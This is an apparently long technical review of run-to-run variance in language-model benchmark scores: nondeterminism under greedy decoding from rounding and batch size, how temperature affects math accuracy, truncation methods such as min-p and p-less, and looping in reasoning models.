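| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 76.2 | 87.8 |

The Open-RS paper reported gains of 10 to 15 points on AIME, AMC and a third contest test. Open-RS2, the best of its three models on AIME 2024, gained only 2.6 points on that test. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement for Open-RS or STILL-3. They found that FastCuRL made modest gains that did not carry over significantly to AIME 2025, and that only DeepScaleR made robust gains across tests.

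Some of these verdicts look too harsh. STILL-3's 6-point gain on AIME 2024 is about as large as the spread between single runs, but it compares averages of ten runs, which vary much less. The standard error of the gain from seeds alone is about 2.3 points, so lucky seeds are an unlikely explanation. Its gains of 1.7 points on AIME 2025 and 1.0 point on AMC are within noise, so STILL-3 may have improved on the 30 problems from 2024 without improving at contest mathematics in general. FastCuRL and DeepScaleR have such similar results that these tests hardly distinguish them.

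Other gains were far too large to be luck. OpenThinker, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on reasoning written by a stronger model, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024, compared with the original model's 12.3%. On AIME 2025, it scored 26.0%, compared with 7.3%. The 2024 gain is about eight times its standard error across random seeds.

### Different answers at temperature zero

Scores can vary between runs even with greedy decoding, which doesn't use the seed. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-4o, on eight multiple-choice tasks. They set the temperature to zero, also fixed the seed, and ran every test ten times. On some tasks, the best and worst runs of the same model differed by as much as 15 points.

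The text of the responses varied more than the chosen answers. With solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4o didn't give ten identical responses to any of the 100 college math questions, but it chose the same option all ten times on half of them. Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model, got 75% of these questions right at least once and only 3% right every time. The abstract's figure of "up to 70%" refers to this kind of gap, between a score that takes the best result on each question and one that takes the worst. The gap between actual runs is much smaller.

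Longer responses tended to vary more. Atil and colleagues also ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimizations, and the output was the same every time. This suggested that the variation came from the methods providers use to serve many users efficiently.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds up to 1,010. A language model does an enormous number of additions to compute its logits, and doing them in a different order produces slightly different logits.

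This usually has no effect on greedy decoding, because the most probable token is well ahead of the next one, but it can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) shows a case in which two greedy answers to the same question diverge. In one run, the model chose "know", with a probability of 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". In the other, it chose "have", with 46.65% against 46.64% for "know".

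A very small error can cause this. The two probabilities in the first run correspond to logits about 0.125 apart, and those in the second to almost equal logits. Yuan and colleagues ran the model in BF16, a common 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 16 and 32, neighboring BF16 numbers are exactly 0.125 apart. If the logits were in that range, rounding one of them to the next value would have been enough to remove the difference.

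Once two runs pick different tokens, the model computes every later token from different text, so the two answers diverge. A one-word difference is often harmless, but in a long chain of thought it can lead the model to choose a different method or make an arithmetic mistake it would otherwise have avoided, and this changes the final answer.

In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) traced these splits by running the same models in BF16 and in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps. Between 49% and 100% of the greedy outputs differed, depending on the model and test. On 100 GSM8K problems with one small model, the median gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001 where the outputs split, compared with 5.9 at matching points in outputs that stayed the same. Rounding errors had built up equally in both groups, so the outputs split because the top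 two tokens were nearly tied. With another model, Qwen2.5-3B, switching formats changed whether the final answer was correct on 19% of GSM8K problems.

Long answers contain more near-ties. Du and colleagues found that the top two logits were less than 0.001 apart at 0.7% to 1.4% of steps. At that rate, a 200-token solution has one to three such steps and a 10,000-token chain of thought has 70 to 140.

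### Why the server's load matters

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows that repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time. A GPU computes many parts of a sum at once, but the software that runs language models generally avoids operations in which the order they finish matters. The popular explanation that the order of addition changes because the GPU combines these parts as they finish is therefore mostly wrong.

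The article identifies batch size as the main cause. A server saves time by processing requests from many users in a batch. When the batch is large, each GPU core can add up whole sums. When it is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum across several cores and combine the parts, which changes the order of addition. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can neither see nor control. *Detent* (2026) lists other choices that depend on the batch, such as the method for combining results from several GPUs.

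Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct responses, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, and 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" while 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so the experiment shows how easily the text changes but doesn't measure how often a change makes an answer wrong.

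Batch-invariant computation fixes this by keeping the order of additions for each request the same whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 responses were identical, but it was slower. A server running a smaller model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short responses in its normal mode, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement.

Later work confirms that the slowdown is a serious obstacle. In *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed deterministic output forced the other ten in its batch through the slower programs too, and the server produced 56% fewer tokens per second. *BlockLock* (2026) reports that the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, a widely used serving program, still more than doubles the response time. The paper instead proposes fixing the size and layout of the batch and leaving the fast programs unchanged, which increased response time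 by only 5.4% to 6.9%.

### Number formats, hardware and evaluation software

Yuan and colleagues measured how much accuracy under greedy decoding varies with hardware and batch size. They ran four open-weight models with every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They tested each of these 12 set-ups in BF16, FP16 and FP32, a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the set-ups, in percentage points.

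| Model | AIME 2024: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | MATH-500: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The two reasoning models varied most on AIME, where their responses were long. When the set-up changed, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16 gave different responses to almost every MATH-500 problem, with the first difference after about 65 tokens on average. In FP32, the responses differed on 5.8% of the problems according to the appendix and 2.2% according to the main text.

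Hochlehnert and colleagues sampled R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME with ten different seeds and found a standard deviation of 6.3 points, compared with the 9.2 points for greedy decoding on changing equipment. Both figures are rough, and the true values could be equal, but greedy decoding under those conditions was evidently no steadier than random sampling.

Rounding affects random sampling too, because a slightly different probability can change which token a given random number selects. Yuan and colleagues sampled from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at a temperature of 0.7 in BF16 and compared six set-ups. The standard deviation in accuracy between set-ups was 1.7 points when they averaged 16 runs per set-up, and 0.4 points when they averaged 64. Changing only the seeds should give about 1.6 and 0.8 points. Changing the set-up therefore seems to act like changing the seed, with no clear effect on the model's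 average accuracy.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran two models on five computing clusters. AIME accuracy differed between clusters by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for the other, although they averaged over several seeds. If they used ten seeds per cluster, as they usually did for AIME, chance alone would make the best and worst of five identical clusters differ by 3 to 6 points on average. The differences they saw may therefore be due more to chance than to hardware.

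Evaluation software can also change a model's average score. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared lighteval and evalchemy using the same seeds and hardware. On AIME 2024, R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6% with both, but S1.1-7B scored 22.2% with lighteval and 17.7% with evalchemy. They describe such effects as generally small, at 1 to 2 percentage points, although this gap is 4.5. With only three seeds, even that gap could be chance. But if one program uses a worse prompt template or marks correct answers wrong, more runs will not correct the error.

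### Commercial models

Users of commercial models can't choose the number format or keep the batch size constant. According to *GYROval* (2026), Anthropic's documentation warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs at temperature zero, and no hosted service guarantees determinism.

Providers can also make mistakes in the sampling code. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a bug, discovered in December 2024, that made the company's software for TPUs, Google's AI chips, occasionally drop the most probable token at temperature zero. The model computed probabilities in the 16-bit format BF16, but the software converted some operations to a 32-bit format.

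In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran twelve models 30 times each on six tasks, mostly through commercial services. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, OpenAI's o4-mini outscored Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88% of paired runs, so a single run of each model would have given a tie or the opposite ranking about one time in eight. They also tested a selection of prompting methods at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7, and scores varied from run to run about as much at 0 as at 0.7.

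The variation is larger on some tests than others. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), five runs of Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and a DeepSeek model had standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.6 points. *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026) found a standard error of 3.93 points over five runs of GPT-5.5 in one condition on a 48-item test, which is a standard deviation of 8.8 points, or about four items per run. This condition was an exception, and the experiment shuffled the items before each run, which may have added to the variation.

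A model's responses can vary without changing its score. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 6 to 11 different versions of a program per experiment at temperature zero. All of them were correct, and they differed in things like variable names and comments. Small differences can matter more in tasks that take many steps. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) tested coding agents built on open-weight models, and one agent using Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of its tasks in each of ten runs at temperature zero.

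### Reproducing a score

Reproducing a response word for word requires the same arithmetic in the same order, which in practice means the same hardware and software with batch-invariant computation. Using FP32 comes close to this, but Yuan and colleagues estimate that it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Reproducing a score is easier, because averaging over many runs reduces the effect of luck. Yuan and colleagues recommend random sampling with several runs and error bars when there is enough computing power, and FP32 for single greedy runs.

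Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for a test as small as AIME. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of ten runs has a standard error of 1.6 points from random variation in the answers. Reducing that to 1 point takes 25 runs, and measuring the difference between two settings with the same precision takes 50 runs of each. On MATH-500, where the standard deviation is nearer 1 point, three runs reduce the standard error to 0.6. More runs don't reduce the error from having only 30 questions on AIME or 500 on MATH-500.

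Anyone who wants to repeat the test also needs to know:

- The exact model version, the date of the test, and the number of runs with their seeds.
- The temperature and truncation settings, and whether they took effect. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes a routing service that accepted a temperature setting for OpenAI reasoning models without an error, although OpenAI's own service rejects it.
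- The full prompt, including the chat template, which is the formatting that marks where each speaker's text begins and ends. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions did worse without it.
- The maximum response length.
- The number format, the type and number of GPUs, the batch size and the serving software, where the tester controls them.
- The evaluation program and its answer-extraction rule, preferably with the raw responses so that others can grade them again.

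## Temperature and single answers to math problems

When a model gives a single answer to a math problem, greedy decoding (temperature zero) scores slightly higher than sampling in most tests, but not for every model or question. People often choose temperature zero for these problems because each has only one right answer and greedy decoding seems the surest way to get the model's best guess.

### The likeliest solution and the likeliest answer

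Even when greedy decoding finds the most probable solution, it can miss the most probable answer, because several solutions can end in the same answer. Suppose a model has three ways to solve a problem, and its first token decides which one it uses. At T = 1, it uses the first with probability 0.4 and gets 12, which is wrong. It uses each of the other two with probability 0.3 and gets 15, which is right. The most probable answer is 15, with probability 0.6, but greedy decoding always uses the first solution and scores 0%. Sampling at T = 1 scores 60% on average.

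If instead the 0.4 path is right and the other two are wrong, greedy decoding scores 100% and sampling at T = 1 scores 40%.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, give an example of a question on which greedy decoding did better than sampling. A boy has paid $60 for ten karate classes, and his parents won't sign him up again if the cost comes to more than $10 per class attended. How many can he miss? He has to attend six, so the answer is four. Qwen2-7B, a small open-weight model, got this right with greedy decoding but wrong in 89% of 128 samples at T = 1.

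Song and colleagues take this as a sign that sampling can harm reasoning, but the greedy solution is also faulty. It divides $60 by ten classes to get a price of $6 each, then subtracts 6 from 10 to get 4. The answer is correct only by coincidence, because 60/10 is also the number of classes he must attend. The samples shown in the paper do the same division and then make different mistakes, ending at 10, 1, 16 and 9. The model apparently couldn't solve this problem at any temperature.

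### How single questions respond to temperature

Orly and colleagues define a question's temperature profile as a model's chance of answering it correctly, plotted against temperature. They measured profiles on MATH-500 at temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0 for GPT-OSS 20B, Mistral 7B Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-0.6B. They switched off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning and started GPT-OSS 20B's replies in the part reserved for its final answer, so the results apply to short solutions. They drew 1,500 samples at each temperature (750 for Qwen3-8B). With 1,500 samples, the standard error of a point near 50% is about 1.3 percentage points, small enough to see the shape of each curve.

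The accuracy curve must start at one or zero and end near zero, because the model writes nonsense at high temperatures. A curve with a single peak can therefore only fall from the start or rise to a peak and then fall, and these are the two common shapes.

The single peak is less certain, because Orly and colleagues smoothed the measurements by fitting each question with a curve that could have only one peak. They report that most of the few departures from the pattern were hard to distinguish from statistical error.

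Harder questions tend to have a narrower range of temperatures that work well. Orly and colleagues define a question's hardness as the number of attempts needed for a 63% chance of at least one success, and its efficient range as the temperatures at which the chance of success is at least half its maximum. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the range narrowed by about 0.39 for each tenfold increase in hardness. For Mistral 7B it narrowed by only 0.05, and hardness accounted for 2% of the variation between questions. Among questions whose best temperature was above 0.1, that temperature rose with hardness for three of the models (from 0.74 to 0.90 for GPT-OSS 20B, for instance) and fell for Qwen3-8B, from 1.14 to 0.99. Knowing that a problem is hard is therefore only a weak reason to raise the temperature.

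When a test includes both kinds of three-path problem, their changes in accuracy can cancel out in the average. The next table applies the temperature formula to each kind and gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Temperature | 0.4 path wrong | 0.4 path right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 39 | 61 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 53 | 47 | 50 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| 2 | 63 | 37 | 50 |

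A test with equal numbers of the two kinds of problem would give 50% accuracy at every temperature. If 60% of the problems were the kind that greedy decoding gets right, accuracy would fall from 60% at temperature zero to 49% at 0.5 and 48% at 1, so most of the loss would come from the first small step away from zero. Real tests also contain many questions on which the model is nearly certain, rightly or wrongly, so average accuracy changes even less with temperature.

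Orly and colleagues publish full averages only for programming questions, but these follow the same pattern: accuracy stays flat and then collapses as temperature rises. The figures are single-answer accuracies in percent and exclude questions the model almost never solved.

| Temperature | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS 20B | Mistral 7B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58.5 | 34.4 | 17.8 | 1.1 |
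| 0.5 | 58.0 | 38.9 | 18.1 | 4.7 |
| 1.0 | 57.3 | 40.2 | 14.3 | 3.6 |
| 1.5 | 56.3 | 21.4 | 5.2 | 0.3 |
| 2.0 | 50.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Between 0.1 and 1.0, Qwen3-8B lost about one point, Mistral 7B lost three or four and GPT-OSS 20B gained almost six. No single temperature suited all of them. On MATH-500, the best temperature for a single answer was 0.2 for three of the models and 0.9 for Qwen3-8B, although Orly and colleagues chose and scored these temperatures on the same questions. (Their main interest was how to divide many samples among several temperatures.)

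### An early sweep that found no effect

The best-known temperature sweep, by Renze and Guven, is now mainly of historical interest. They tested nine models from 2022 to 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 100 multiple-choice questions from ten sets, two of them mathematical. Each model answered every question ten times at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1.0, and no model's accuracy changed significantly. Only GPT-3.5 was tested at temperatures above 1.0. Its accuracy began to drop above that point and reached zero at about 1.6, where its text was incoherent.

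Renze and Guven's finding of no significant effect is weaker evidence than it sounds because they used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the per-question accuracies together and checks whether some temperatures tend to rank higher. The test treats the eleven temperatures as if each had its own set of questions, although they all shared the same ones, so it is less precise than a paired comparison.

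The published results show that the test was insensitive. With independent groups and no effect of temperature, the test statistic would average 10 and would fall below 4 only about one time in twenty. It fell below 4 for seven of the nine models. Values this low are expected when an unpaired test is applied to paired data. Renze and Guven also mention that most models' accuracy declined gradually as the temperature rose, though not significantly, and this test could easily have missed a decline of a few points.

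Renze and Guven also ran GPT-3.5 on 1,000 questions, 100 from each of ten sets. Temperature again had no significant effect overall (p = 0.40), but it did on SAT math questions (p = 0.019) and on analytical reasoning questions from the law school admission test (p < 0.001). After a Bonferroni correction for ten sets, only the law school result remains significant. They traced both results to temperature zero, where the ten attempts at a question tended to be all right or all wrong. Accuracy on individual questions changed significantly between temperatures, but average accuracy stayed about the same, as it does in the three-path table.

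They recommended a temperature of zero for problem-solving, because it makes results easier to reproduce at no cost in accuracy.

### Greedy decoding against sampling

Song and colleagues found much clearer differences on GSM8K, whose answers are numbers rather than multiple-choice options. They compared one greedy run with the average of 128 runs at T = 1 without truncation. The table gives accuracy in percent.

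| Model | Greedy | Sampled, T = 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.5 | 83.8 | 0.7 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 74.5 | 73.1 | 1.4 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 82.9 | 81.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.6 | 64.4 | 3.2 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 85.4 | 81.7 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.9 | 42.0 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | 83.5 | 72.0 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 31.7 | 14.3 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 63.1 | 36.5 | 26.6 |

Greedy decoding scored higher than sampling for every model. The gap for GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model, is within noise, but the gaps for the Qwen2 models are much larger than noise. Size doesn't explain the pattern, since the largest Yi model lost more points with sampling than the two smaller ones. The decoding method could also change which model scored higher. Qwen2-7B beat Yi-1.5-9B by 0.6 points with greedy decoding but trailed it by 9 points with sampling.

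If a model answers 1,319 questions independently, its score cannot have a standard deviation above 1.4 points between runs, even if each answer has a 50% chance of being correct. Song and colleagues report standard deviations of 2.5 points for Llama-3-8B and 3.2 for Qwen2-1.5B, so something other than independent chance must have differed between their runs. It is unlikely to account for a gap of 27 points, but it makes the smaller gaps less certain.

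More recent comparisons, mostly by researchers who were studying something else, found smaller gaps:

- *Hard or Just Unreached?* (2026) compared greedy decoding with the average of six sampled runs for four models of 3 to 12 billion weights, on 1,000 questions per test. Greedy decoding was ahead by 0.1 to 2.2 points on GSM8K and by 0 to 2.8 points on MATH.
- *Entropy Regularization* (2026) reports a greedy advantage over T = 0.8 of 0.9 points on GSM8K and 0.4 on MATH.
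- *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found an advantage of about 3 points over T = 0.8, averaged over five stages of one model's training, but on only 200 GSM8K problems.
- *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) gives confidence intervals for models from the Qwen2.5 family. In four comparisons on GSM8K and MATH-500, greedy decoding ranged from 1.2 points behind to 5.7 points ahead. Only the largest difference was significant (p = 0.031), and it would not survive a correction for four comparisons.

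Most of these gaps are individually within noise, but nearly all favor greedy decoding, so it probably has a small advantage for typical models that write short solutions. Sampling likely does worse because it occasionally picks a worse token than the most probable one, an explanation that *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* also gives. The three-path example shows that picking a less probable token can also lead to a correct answer where greedy decoding would fail, but in these tests sampling seems to have lost slightly more correct answers than it gained.

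The most precise check is on a related quantity, how much step-by-step reasoning adds to accuracy. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) measured this gain using greedy decoding in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*. To test whether greedy decoding had affected the result, they reran five models (Gemma 3 12B, Llama 2 13B, Mistral NeMo, Phi-3-medium and Qwen3-14B) on all of MATH-500 at T = 0.7. Each model answered every question under four prompt templates, for a total of 10,000 answers per condition across the five models.

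The experimenters computed the gain from reasoning in two ways. The first compared step-by-step answers with answers to prompts that asked for only the result, although some models reasoned anyway. Sampling changed this gain by −0.2 points (95% interval −1.4 to 1.0). The second compared step-by-step answers with forced answers, for which the experimenters wrote the opening of the answer and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens. Sampling changed that gain by −0.7 points (95% interval −1.8 to 0.4).

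Both intervals include zero, but they describe a difference between two accuracies, that of step-by-step answers and that of very short forced answers, so T = 0.7 could have lowered both by the same amount without changing the gain. If the forced answers stayed about as accurate as before, the step-by-step answers lost no more than about two points, which fits the small gaps that other researchers found at T = 0.8.

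Greedy decoding is much worse for some models. In *Beyond Sharpening*, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 12.7% of a set of math problems with greedy decoding and 31.5% at T = 0.6. This was before the paper's further training, and the model tended to repeat the problem instead of solving it. A few training steps fixed most of this, mainly by changing the first tokens of the response. Consistent with this, *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) found that trained Qwen2.5-Math models' scores differed by at most 1.7 points between greedy decoding and sampling. But a model that writes long chains of thought lost 12 to 18 points under greedy decoding because it got stuck in loops.

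### Why accuracy collapses at high temperatures

As the temperature rises, accuracy declines gently at first and then steeply. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from nearly normal at 1.0 to zero at about 1.6, and GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy on programming questions fell from 36% at 1.2 to 10% at 1.7. Song and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B performed poorly on GSM8K problems at 1.5.

A simple model explains why the fall is so steep. Suppose that at every step there is one sensible token and 100,000 nonsense tokens, each with a logit 20 below that of the sensible one. At temperature T, the odds of drawing a nonsense token are then 100,000 × exp(−20/T) to 1. The last column of the table gives the chance that a 200-token solution contains no nonsense tokens.

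| Temperature | Chance of nonsense per token | Chance of a clean solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.000004% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 0.02% | 96% |
| 1.1 | 0.13% | 78% |
| 1.2 | 0.57% | 32% |
| 1.3 | 2.0% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 14% | 0% |

Token probabilities depend exponentially on the inverse of temperature, so raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 makes a nonsense token about a hundred times as likely at each step. Below 1.0, nonsense tokens are so rare that halving or doubling their probability doesn't change the score, which helps explain why accuracy stays flat in that range in most temperature sweeps.

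In this model, the effect of temperature depends only on the ratio of the gap to the temperature. If the gap were 30 instead of 20, every temperature in the table would be 1.5 times as high, and the collapse would come at about 1.8 instead of 1.2. Models with wider gaps between sensible and senseless tokens should therefore tolerate higher temperatures. This may be why Qwen3-8B still solved half of its programming questions at a temperature of 2.0, while GPT-OSS 20B solved almost none. For longer solutions, the collapse comes at slightly lower temperatures. With 2,000 tokens, the chance of a clean solution would fall to 66% at T = 1.0 and 8% at T = 1.1.

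### How truncation delays the collapse

Truncation can postpone the collapse or prevent it, depending on how a method's cutoff responds to temperature.

Top-p with p = 0.9 removes every nonsense token as long as their combined probability is below 10%. In the simple model, this works up to a temperature of about 1.46. Above that, the sensible token has less than 90% of the probability, so top-p also keeps some nonsense tokens.

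Min-p applies its cutoff to each token separately. With a fraction of 0.1, it drops every token whose logit is more than 2.3 × T below the highest (2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10). In the simple model, it would exclude the nonsense tokens up to a temperature of 8.7. In a real model, some bad tokens have logits much closer to the highest, and min-p admits them one by one as T rises. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Top-nσ*, asked Llama-3-8B for a random digit. At T = 1, min-p kept only digits. At T = 1.5, the highest probability had fallen to 0.04 and the cutoff to 0.004, so min-p also admitted the token "123" and a blank space.

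Tang and colleagues proposed top-n-sigma in response, because temperature doesn't affect which tokens it keeps. Its default cutoff is one standard deviation of the logits, which they put at about 2.2 in a typical case. With that cutoff, the method keeps nearly the same tokens at any temperature as min-p keeps at T = 1. They report that it outperformed earlier methods on reasoning tests, especially at high temperatures.

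*p-less Sampling* (Tan, Wu and Howard, 2025) proposes a method with no setting to choose. Its cutoff is the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens, which is the chance that two independent draws would give the same token. The paper compares it on GSM8K with several other methods, including top-p at 0.9 and min-p at 0.1. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Method | T = 0.5 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 | T = 2.0 |
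|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | top-p | 25.3 | 25.1 | 23.8 | 2.0 |
| | min-p | 26.9 | 26.1 | 25.3 | 24.0 |
| | p-less | 27.1 | 26.9 | 27.0 | 25.3 |
| Mistral-7B | top-p | 57.0 | 56.9 | 46.9 | 0.2 |
| | min-p | 56.5 | 55.0 | 50.6 | 45.7 |
| | p-less | 58.1 | 57.5 | 55.3 | 53.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | top-p | 92.9 | 92.3 | 91.2 | 61.7 |
| | min-p | 93.2 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 91.7 |
| | p-less | 93.1 | 93.3 | 93.0 | 92.8 |

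At temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0, the methods are within 2.5 points of one another for every model, which is within noise for single runs on GSM8K. Only the Llama-2-7B figures are averages, taken over three random seeds. At 2.0 the differences are much larger. Top-p's accuracy collapsed for both small models, while min-p and p-less kept most of theirs. No method did better at 1.5 or 2.0 than at 0.5, so truncation prevented losses at high temperatures but produced no gains there.

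P-less probably holds up so well because it is close to greedy decoding. It keeps only tokens that are at least as probable as the sum of the squared probabilities, which is the average token probability when each token is weighted by its own probability. When only two tokens are plausible, this average lies between their probabilities, so p-less drops the less likely one unless they are tied. In the three-path problem, the cutoff is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.34, so p-less keeps only the wrong path and scores 0%, as greedy decoding does.

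Tan and colleagues argue that p-less does more than pick the most likely token, because it did much better than greedy decoding on creative writing, where many tokens are about equally plausible. On math, they describe its accuracy as similar to or better than that of greedy decoding. A user who wants one answer to a math problem could get most of the benefit of p-less by setting the temperature to zero.

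Truncation can restore only the accuracy lost at high temperature, and some models lose little. When La Rosa added six models to the study of small models, he or she first tested each one without truncation at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. A model went on to the full comparison of truncation methods only if, between 0.7 and 1.3, its accuracy fell by at least 15 points, or it reached the length limit or missed the requested answer format at least 20 points more often.

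### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues, who introduced min-p in 2024, supported it partly with human ratings of generated text. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) reanalyses those ratings and lists four problems with them. The original paper said that readers had compared min-p with top-p. It did not mention that they had also rated text sampled without truncation, and it left out those scores, which made up a third of all the scores collected. After the critics pointed this out, Nguyen and colleagues added the missing scores to a table in the final version but, according to the critics, did not revise the description of the method or the conclusions to match.

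Comparing min-p only with top-p cannot show whether min-p produces better text than sampling without truncation, which is the natural baseline.

The ratings don't directly measure math accuracy. The GSM8K results of Tan and colleagues are more useful here, and they were promoting a rival method, so they had no reason to favor min-p. Min-p beat top-p by 22 to 46 points at T = 2.0. At T = 1.0, it was ahead by 1.0 point for Llama-2-7B and 0.1 for Llama-3-70B, and behind by 1.9 for Mistral-7B. Tang and colleagues offer a reason for the near tie. They prove that min-p with a fraction of 0.1 and top-p with p = 0.9 keep the same tokens if the logits are spread evenly over a very wide range, and real models seem to come close enough to this at low temperatures for the two methods to behave alike. For math, min-p's advantage therefore appears at high temperatures, which someone who wants a single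 answer has no reason to use.

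## Temperature in reasoning models, and the settings providers now fix

Greedy decoding does slightly better than sampling when a model writes a short solution. It does much worse for many reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens before they answer, because they often repeat the same text until they reach their length limit. High temperatures also harm long answers more than short ones. Developers of reasoning models therefore recommend a particular temperature, usually between 0.6 and 1.0, and users of several of the newest commercial models can no longer change the temperature.

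### How a loop keeps going

Language models learn from their training text that a phrase that has appeared once is likely to appear again, and even more likely if it has appeared three times in a row. This usually helps, for example when a model copies an equation from one line to the next. But in a long chain of thought, a model may write "Wait, let me check this again", redo a calculation and then write the same sentence again, and each repetition makes the next one more likely.

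Under greedy decoding, the loop continues as long as the repeated token is the most probable one at every step, whether its probability is 51% or 99%. Each pass changes the preceding text slightly, which can end the loop but usually makes more repetition likely. With sampling, the model has some chance on every pass of drawing a different token and leaving the loop.

That chance depends strongly on temperature. Suppose each pass through the loop is 50 tokens long and contains one point where the model could leave, so a limit of 32,000 tokens allows 640 passes. Suppose also that the chance of repeating at T = 1 is 90% early in the loop and 99% later. The table applies the temperature formula to both stages.

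| Temperature | Chance of leaving per pass, early | Chance of leaving per pass, late | Chance of leaving within 640 late passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.07% | 0.00002% | 0.01% |
| 0.6 | 2.5% | 0.05% | 26% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 1% | 99.8% |

At a temperature of 0.6, the model is likely to escape a loop early on, but not once the loop is well established. A temperature of 0.3 is hardly better than greedy decoding.

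### Greedy decoding on long math problems

The broadest evidence comes from *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested six open-weight reasoning models on 123 problems from AIME and HMMT, a contest run by Harvard and MIT students. They also tested four models on 194 problems from AIME and the hardest level of MATH-500. The models had 1.5 to 30 billion weights and could write up to 32,000 tokens per problem.

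Greedy decoding averaged 30.6% accuracy on AIME and HMMT, and 42.1% on AIME and MATH-500. The table shows the average accuracy (%) with three truncation methods.

| Method | AIME and HMMT: T = 0.6 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.3 | AIME and MATH-500: T = 0.6 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p (0.95) | 42.4 | 37.5 | 27.4 | 57.2 | 57.1 | 39.2 |
| Top-n-sigma | 41.2 | 39.6 | 40.2 | 57.4 | 58.2 | 57.9 |
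| P-less | 31.2 | 33.1 | 37.5 | 43.6 | 46.4 | 51.2 |

Greedy decoding scored 12 and 15 points below top-p at a temperature of 0.6 on the two sets of problems. Between 50% and 61% of the greedy answers ended in a loop, compared with 3% to 21% of those sampled with top-n-sigma. All these scores are averages over several models, so a particular model may have lost much more or much less. Top-p at a temperature of 1.3 scored lower than greedy decoding on both sets, although Roush and colleagues call greedy decoding the worst option on both.

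The p-less results suggest that the lack of randomness causes the drop in accuracy. P-less is close to greedy decoding. In a separate writing test at T = 1, it left the model only one token to choose from at 93% of steps. On the math problems at T = 0.6, it scored within two points of greedy decoding. Raising the temperature to 1.3 lets more tokens through, and its accuracy rose by 6 to 8 points. But on the short GSM8K solutions in the previous section, staying close to greedy decoding was an advantage.

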